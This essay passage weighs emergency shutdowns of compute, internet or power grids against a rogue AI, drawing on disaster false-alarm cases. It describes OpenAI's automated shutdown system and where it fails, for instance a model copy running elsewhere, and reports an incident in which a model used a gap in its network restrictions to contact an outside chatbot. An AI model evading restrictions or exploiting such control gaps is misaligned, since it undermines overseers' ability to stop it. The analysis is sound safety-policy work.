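People accept these systems for four main reasons. The systems directly measure the quantity that matters, such as a price, a reactor's power or a grid's frequency. Engineers know that the halted state is usually safer. Operators can reset the systems fairly quickly, although a reactor may need a day or more. The systems also operate often enough, in tests or in real use, for engineers to find their faults. The next table applies these four conditions to the drastic actions.

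| Condition | Compute shutdown | Internet cut | Grid cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly measured quantity | No, because computing use and traffic don't show who is in control | Partly, because operators can measure a surge in traffic but not its purpose | Yes for a failing grid, no for an AI |
| Known safe state | Yes for one experiment, no for a data centre that hospitals use | No, because emergency services and utilities need the network | Yes for most equipment, no for patients |
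| Quick reset | Minutes for one program, days for many buildings | Minutes to hours for routes, weeks for cables | Under an hour for some customers, a day or more after a collapse |
| Frequent use | Possible for single programs, never tried nationally | Common in some countries, but rarely against a technical threat | Yes locally, no for a whole grid |

None of the three actions meets all four conditions at national scale. The case for an automatic trigger is much stronger for a single AI program or one data centre's outside connections, where a mistake does little harm and engineers can practise every week.

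### OpenAI's automatic shutdown

OpenAI has built a system at about that scale. It told two members of Congress in a letter that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company didn't provide the log of the July attack that the members had asked for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools* reports that one of them, Greg Casar, called this "deeply concerning".

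The September incident that led OpenAI to pause training showed that its procedures for stopping a run still needed much improvement. The model had used a gap in its network restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it manually two and a half hours later.

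On 9 November OpenAI announced a central stopping system for its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with the central service that the number is still valid. A monitoring system can cancel the number without human approval, and the job then gets no further output from any model. The cutoff takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to reduce the number of checks. OpenAI's announcement, *Control Room*, says that the system also stops all output if the central service fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this safeguard already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon apply to the rest.

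Stopping everything when the central service fails is a sensible default for a laboratory. An AI couldn't keep itself running by attacking the service, and a needless stop would delay only research. If hospitals relied on the same models, though, the default would let anyone who disabled the service cut off the hospitals' access to them.

The system seems to meet two of the four conditions, a known safe state and a quick reset. It could also meet the condition of frequent use, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often the system stops jobs, how many of those stops were false alarms, or any independent test results. It doesn't meet the condition of a directly measured quantity, because the monitor is another AI model judging whether behaviour looks dangerous. The 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided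 to stop the job, and in September that decision caused most of the delay. The system also couldn't stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, because the copy wouldn't need OpenAI's permission to continue.

Larger pauses are harder to reverse quickly. OpenAI has described a monitor for long tasks, one of several safeguards, that pauses a single session and lets the user continue if the alarm was false. But after the July attack, OpenAI kept a significant number of research jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

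Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety documents name someone who may expand a model's use but don't identify who may pause or restrict it. The companies may have made these appointments privately. Someone also has to control the settings of an automatic trigger. It would be sensible to require two people to approve any change to the alarm level, since one person could otherwise disable the trigger or set it off at will.

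### How governments use the power to cut the Internet

Governments usually cut the Internet for reasons other than stopping a technical threat. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 125 were related to armed conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to school exams, with some counted in more than one category. In Iraq, officials cut the whole country's connection 36 times between May and September to try to prevent cheating in exams.

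The count comes from Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns, and it includes blocked apps, deliberately slowed connections and attacks by foreign forces. Most entries are therefore not complete national shutdowns. UN Geneva (2026) gives a lower figure, at least 300 incidents over two years. That figure is based partly on Access Now's data, so it may be a one-year total misreported as covering two years.

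The reasons governments gave for shutdowns are less reliable than the count of shutdowns. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns. When they gave a reason, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Rosson and Anthonio link 70 of the year's shutdowns to killings, torture or other grave abuses at the same time and place. In Tanzania, a five-day national blackout hid a violent crackdown on protesters after the October election had begun.

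A government that acquired new equipment and legal powers to stop an out-of-control AI could use them far more often for other purposes. This risk of abuse is a drawback of creating the powers, even if nobody ever orders a shutdown because of an AI.

### Safeguards

An emergency order should expire automatically unless somebody extends it, but expiry does little if the official who gave the order can renew it. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025, because presidents had renewed it every year. Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 of the internet shutdowns in 2025 continued into 2026.

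Requiring a different body to approve any extension of an order is a stronger limit. Spain's government can declare a state of alarm for 15 days, but the lower house of parliament must approve any extension. The house approved six extensions in the spring of 2020. That October it approved a single extension of six months, which the Constitutional Court later ruled unlawful, partly because it left parliament with too little control. The law should therefore also limit the length of each extension.

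A strict expiry date could be dangerous if the threat were real. In the earlier stand-down example, officials needed ten days of clean inspections, and an order that expired after two days would have released a hidden copy of the AI. The body that votes on extensions needs a way to meet without the Internet or mains electricity. A small standing committee that includes opposition members might manage this more easily than a full parliament.

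Courts could review an order within days if judges were on call. Under a comparable procedure in US surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. Ordinary lawsuits take much longer. In 2025, about two years after Senegal's Internet shutdowns, a West African regional court ruled that they had been unlawful.

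A court can more easily check an order against the evidence if officials publish their reasons. Officials could give secret evidence to the judges at once and publish it later. In January 2020, in a case about Kashmir, India's Supreme Court ruled that officials must publish orders suspending the Internet and can't suspend it indefinitely. But fast mobile Internet didn't return throughout Kashmir until February 2021, and India recorded 65 Internet shutdowns in 2025, more than any country except Myanmar.

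Compensation would spread the cost of an order more fairly and could make the operators of data centres and hospitals more willing to obey. If the government paid only after false alarms, officials would have a financial reason to insist that the threat had been real. A fixed daily rate, paid whether or not the threat was real, would be better. The money should come from a central fund, because even a modest rate could deter officials from ordering a necessary shutdown if their own department had to pay it.

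## Why officials hesitate, and what repeated false alarms do

Expiry dates and court reviews restrain officials who are too eager to act, but an official with clear authority and good evidence may still wait too long. Everybody can see the harm from a needless shutdown and knows who ordered it, but when a shutdown prevents a disaster, nobody can prove that the disaster would have happened.

Voters seem to reinforce officials' hesitation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared US presidential election results by county with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the paper estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

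An official's personal losses are also limited. In the earlier example, a national shutdown was justified when the probability of a real threat was above 0.02 percent. Suppose the official who decides will lose her job if she either orders a needless shutdown or ignores a real threat. If she cares only about her job, she will act only when the probability is above 50 percent, because she loses no more in a catastrophe than after a false alarm. If people also mistake half of successful shutdowns for needless ones and dismiss her anyway, her threshold rises to 67 percent.

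Most officials care about other people's lives too, so the real distortion is probably smaller. It can also lead officials to act too readily, if the public would forgive them for a false alarm but never for a missed attack.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

In August 1976 the prefect of Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, evacuated about 73,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière. No major eruption followed. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year when the volcano exploded on 8 July, throwing out steam and old rock. Scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was also rising, which could cause an eruption like the one at Mont Pelée on nearby Martinique that killed about 28,000 people in 1902.

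*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) describes what the prefect heard and when. On 10 August the volcanologist John Tomblin put the chance that magma was present at 25 percent, and the chance of a large eruption if it was at 50 percent, for a combined chance of 12.5 percent. Two days later, scientists reported that an ash sample contained 40 percent fresh volcanic glass, a sign of magma near the surface. On 15 August three scientists, including Tomblin, told officials that the process was irreversible, and the prefect ordered everyone to leave. The evacuation took less than a day and injured nobody, though about 2,000 people refused to go.

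The glass had been wrongly identified as fresh, but it came from the deposits of an eruption in about 1530. By 20 September the prefect had heard that the ash contained no fresh glass. He reopened some towns in October, but the evacuation didn't end until 15 December. It cost about $342 million at the time. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, write that some people in Guadeloupe still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and that it left a distrust of science.

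Hincks and colleagues tested the decision to evacuate by asking seven volcanologists how strongly each observation available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. The combined answers gave a probability, as of 31 August, of about 40 percent that magma would erupt within three months and 50 percent that nothing would erupt. The researchers conclude that the evacuation was defensible. The volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended, and the researchers admit that some of the estimates may be too high.

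But even Tomblin's lower figure supports the prefect's decision. If an eruption would have killed a tenth of the people in the area, a 12.5 percent chance of one meant about 900 expected deaths. On that assumption, the evacuation cost around $375,000 per expected life saved, or a little over $2 million in today's money, far less than US agencies will spend to prevent a death.

The prefect's estimate on 16 August that the chance of nothing happening was 1 in 10,000 is harder to defend, since Tomblin's figures had implied that a large eruption was unlikely. The delay in sending people home is also harder to defend. Most had to wait weeks or months after the evidence of fresh glass was discredited, and an international committee did not advise their return until mid-November.

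### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nine years later, Colombian officials faced a similar choice at the volcano Nevado del Ruiz and put off evacuation. Tomblin, by then working for the United Nations, inspected the volcano in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan. By August the seismographs were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. Colombia's geological institute pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25 percent of the time worldwide, according to the National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*.

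In October the institute reported that an eruption was certain to cause catastrophic lahars, which are fast flows of mud and rock. Its map showed them burying the town of Armero. A US government geologist said in the Los Angeles Times' *But They Didn’t Know When Volcano Would Erupt* that the maps had fully anticipated the disaster, but that no evidence would have allowed scientists to calculate its date.

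The government was unwilling to accept the economic losses and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Members of Congress complained that the warnings might scare people, and local officials feared a panic. The American team that later investigated found no sign that the warnings had frightened anyone.

On 13 November, ash began falling on Armero at about 5 p.m. The Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation by radio at about 7:30, but the investigators found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. The main eruption began just after 9 p.m., and the mud reached Armero after 11. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) estimates that local officials may have had as much as an hour and three-quarters to sound an alarm. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. About 23,000 people died, about 22,000 of them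 in Armero.

The harm from a false alarm depended heavily on when officials raised it. Evacuating Armero in August could have put residents in temporary housing for months, as in Guadeloupe, so fear of that harm was a reasonable argument against it. By the evening of 13 November, it was a very poor argument, because a false alarm would have meant a wet night on a hillside.

But the late evacuation needed preparation. The National Research Council doubts that people would have left their homes at night, in a storm, for a vague reason, before anyone had seen the mud. The mayor apparently expected the mud to move slowly. Officials had planned a meeting for 15 November to settle how to warn residents, but the mud came two days earlier.

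The probabilities at the two volcanoes were of the same order of magnitude, although they covered different periods. Luck therefore explains much of why one official looks foolish today and the other does not. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* recommends treating a past crisis as one of several ways events could have gone. By that test, the prefect's order was reasonable and the failure to prepare Armero was unreasonable, and both judgments would hold even if the outcomes had been reversed.

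### Swine flu and the Valencia floods

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus resembling one found in pigs. Tests suggested that it had infected at least 200 others on the base. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), found that the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody had asked them for their estimates.

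Vaccination began in October, although the virus had caused no outbreak anywhere else, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. The government stopped in December, after doctors had reported dozens of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes paralysis, among the roughly 40 million people vaccinated. Later investigation raised the count to several hundred. The pandemic never came, and the next administration replaced the official who had championed the programme.

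Ordering the vaccine in March was sensible even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent, but starting vaccinations in October, when no new cases had appeared, was much more doubtful. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited, at some risk that the virus would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

In Valencia, officials acted too late. Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning at about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024, and the University of Valencia had already cancelled that day's classes. The regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m. and sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., after many towns had flooded. About 230 people died in the province.

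The evidence that afternoon was partly reassuring, because the flow in the Poyo ravine, which caused many of the deaths, had risen at midday and then fallen. It later rose enormously, but the river authority's email about this arrived only at 6:43 p.m. That explains some of the delay, but not the 88 minutes between the email and the alert. Telling people to keep off the roads and out of basements does almost no harm, so the morning's forecast should have been enough to justify an alert. Nobody has established how far fear of a false alarm contributed to the delay. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, announced his resignation a year later, so officials can lose their positions over a missed alarm as well as a false one.

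### Do people stop listening?

Officials may also hesitate because they expect a false alarm to weaken the response to the next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The strongest evidence comes from American tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false, allowing for differences such as storm strength. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The study had no data on whether victims had ignored a warning, so some other feature of those areas could be responsible.

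Reducing false alarms doesn't necessarily save lives either, because forecasters usually do it by requiring more evidence before they issue a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters raised their threshold for warnings and missed more tornadoes as a result. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties by similar amounts, so moving the threshold in either direction would do little to reduce casualties.

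In a laboratory, researchers can vary the rate of false alarms and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with only a penalty in a game at stake. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt when no frost came. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. The study had 354 participants and the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

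Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter. People who believed the rate was high were, if anything, more likely to shelter, but their beliefs were unrelated to the actual rate. An earlier survey found that people in counties with more false alarms did respond less. Both studies relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties.

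Evacuations are closer to a drastic action because each household has to spend time and money on them. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned residents of the South Carolina coast who had received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, both of which came ashore elsewhere. Few gave the earlier false alarm as a reason for their later decision.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

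At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, ending with the words "This is not a drill." The warning came from a drill in which a supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded message to test the morning shift. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated, but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill," and an employee sent a real alert. Next TV's *FCC* reports that Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators couldn't tell whether the employee had believed the threat was real.

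A state commander confirmed with the US military at 8:10 that there was no missile. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the state agency announced this on social media at 8:20 but didn't send a correction through the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

The agency spent most of that time working out how to correct the alert. It had no retraction message ready in its software, and its managers thought they needed permission from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which they first telephoned at 8:30, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser found. The state could have retracted the alert without FEMA's approval, according to FEMA's statement in *FEMA* (Hawai’i Free Press). The governor learned of the mistake within two minutes, but he had forgotten his Twitter password and posted nothing until 8:24.

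During the 38 minutes of Hawaii's false missile alert, people mainly looked for information. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets and found that people asked whether the threat was real, passed the warning on and described their fear. Some took cover in bathtubs and storm drains. After the correction, many complained that they hadn't known what to do and said they no longer trusted the authorities. In a separate analysis, Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver found that anxious language on Twitter increased throughout the alert, and that the people who had been calmest beforehand took about two days to settle. Neither analysis can show whether people would obey another missile alert, because Hawaii hasn't sent one.

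### From tornado warnings to a shutdown

About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*. People in some counties receive several warnings a year, so they can learn how often the warnings are right, and a false alarm means perhaps half an hour in a basement. A national shutdown might happen once in a lifetime, and a needless one could kill people. Its effect on trust could be much larger than any the tornado studies measured, and the experience of Guadeloupe suggests it could last for decades.

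Cutting power to a data centre works whether or not the public believes the warning. For such measures, the cry-wolf effect would mostly occur among the officials and companies who have to carry out the next order, or in a legislature that repeals the authority to order them. None of these studies measured either possibility. Mass sheltering depends on millions of households complying, so the tornado and hurricane findings are more relevant there.

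A designer can still estimate how much the cry-wolf effect matters. Suppose a needless shutdown would make the next one a quarter less effective for ten years. In the earlier example, a justified shutdown saves 50 million people, so it would save 12.5 million fewer if a real threat arrived in that time. With a one-in-a-million chance of a threat each week, the expected loss is about 6,500 lives. Adding this to the 10,000 people the shutdown would kill directly raises the action threshold from 0.02 to 0.033 percent. Under these assumptions, the effect justifies requiring somewhat stronger evidence, but not waiting until officials are nearly certain.

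### What could reduce hesitation

The strongest evidence supports making needless actions less harmful. PG&E's shutoffs affected far fewer customers once it could cut power to small sections of its grid. Generators, medicine stocks and food reserves would similarly reduce deaths from a wider shutdown. They would also protect the official, because the public is more likely to forgive a false alarm that killed nobody. But they are hard to fund, since voters apparently give little credit for preparation.

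Experience with volcanic eruptions gives some support for agreeing on thresholds in advance. Before Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, scientists published a scale of five alert levels, and officials widened the evacuation as the level rose. American and Philippine scientists estimate that this saved at least 5,000 lives. Officials can also cite a published rule to defend their decision if nothing happens. But officials can ignore a rule. Guadeloupe had an official plan by March 1976, yet the prefect didn't activate its first alert level after the July explosion.

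Experiments support giving probabilities with a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn found that this improved compliance and decisions, and *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports that probabilities persuaded people to take a costly precaution more often than a flat recommendation did. Giving both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how forecasters reach their recommendations did not adequately replace the numbers. Hincks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people blamed forecasters less in hindsight if the forecast had given a range of probabilities. An official who says before a shutdown that the threat is probably not real will therefore find a false alarm easier to explain than the prefect did, though nobody has tested this on a whole country.

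Legal protection can remove hesitation quickly. In the summer of 1976, the makers of the swine flu vaccine wouldn't supply it because insurers refused to cover them. In August, Congress made the federal government responsible for injury claims, and vaccination could go ahead. In hindsight the vaccination was needless, so the case also shows the danger of protecting people who carry out such actions. In a more careful test, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) that American military doctors spent about 5 percent less on the hospital care of patients who couldn't sue them, and that those patients did no worse. If officials respond similarly, immunity would help only a little. It should also cover honest decisions not to act, or it will favour shutdowns.

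Evidence suggests that compensation makes people more willing to shelter. In a survey in Israel early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94 percent of respondents said they would comply with self-quarantine if the state replaced their lost wages, and 57 percent said they would if it didn't. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior. There is little evidence on whether compensation makes officials more willing to give an order.

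Exercises are probably worthwhile, but studies mostly ask participants whether they feel better prepared, and few follow them into a real emergency. The British clause NC12 would make exercises compulsory for data centres. Exercises should include cancelling a false alarm, which might have exposed Hawaii's lack of a retraction message and its confusion about FEMA. Exercises can also cause false alarms, as they did in Hawaii and at NORAD in 1979. KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC told emergency workers to stop saying "This is not a drill" during drills.

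Near-miss reporting gives designers the false-alarm rates they need to set a threshold. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. They have sent in more than two million reports. It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, but the volume of reports suggests that people will describe their errors when it is safe to do so. The state of Hawaii fired the employee who sent the missile alert. He had initially refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, Maui Now reports, and they had to rely on a written statement he had given the state.
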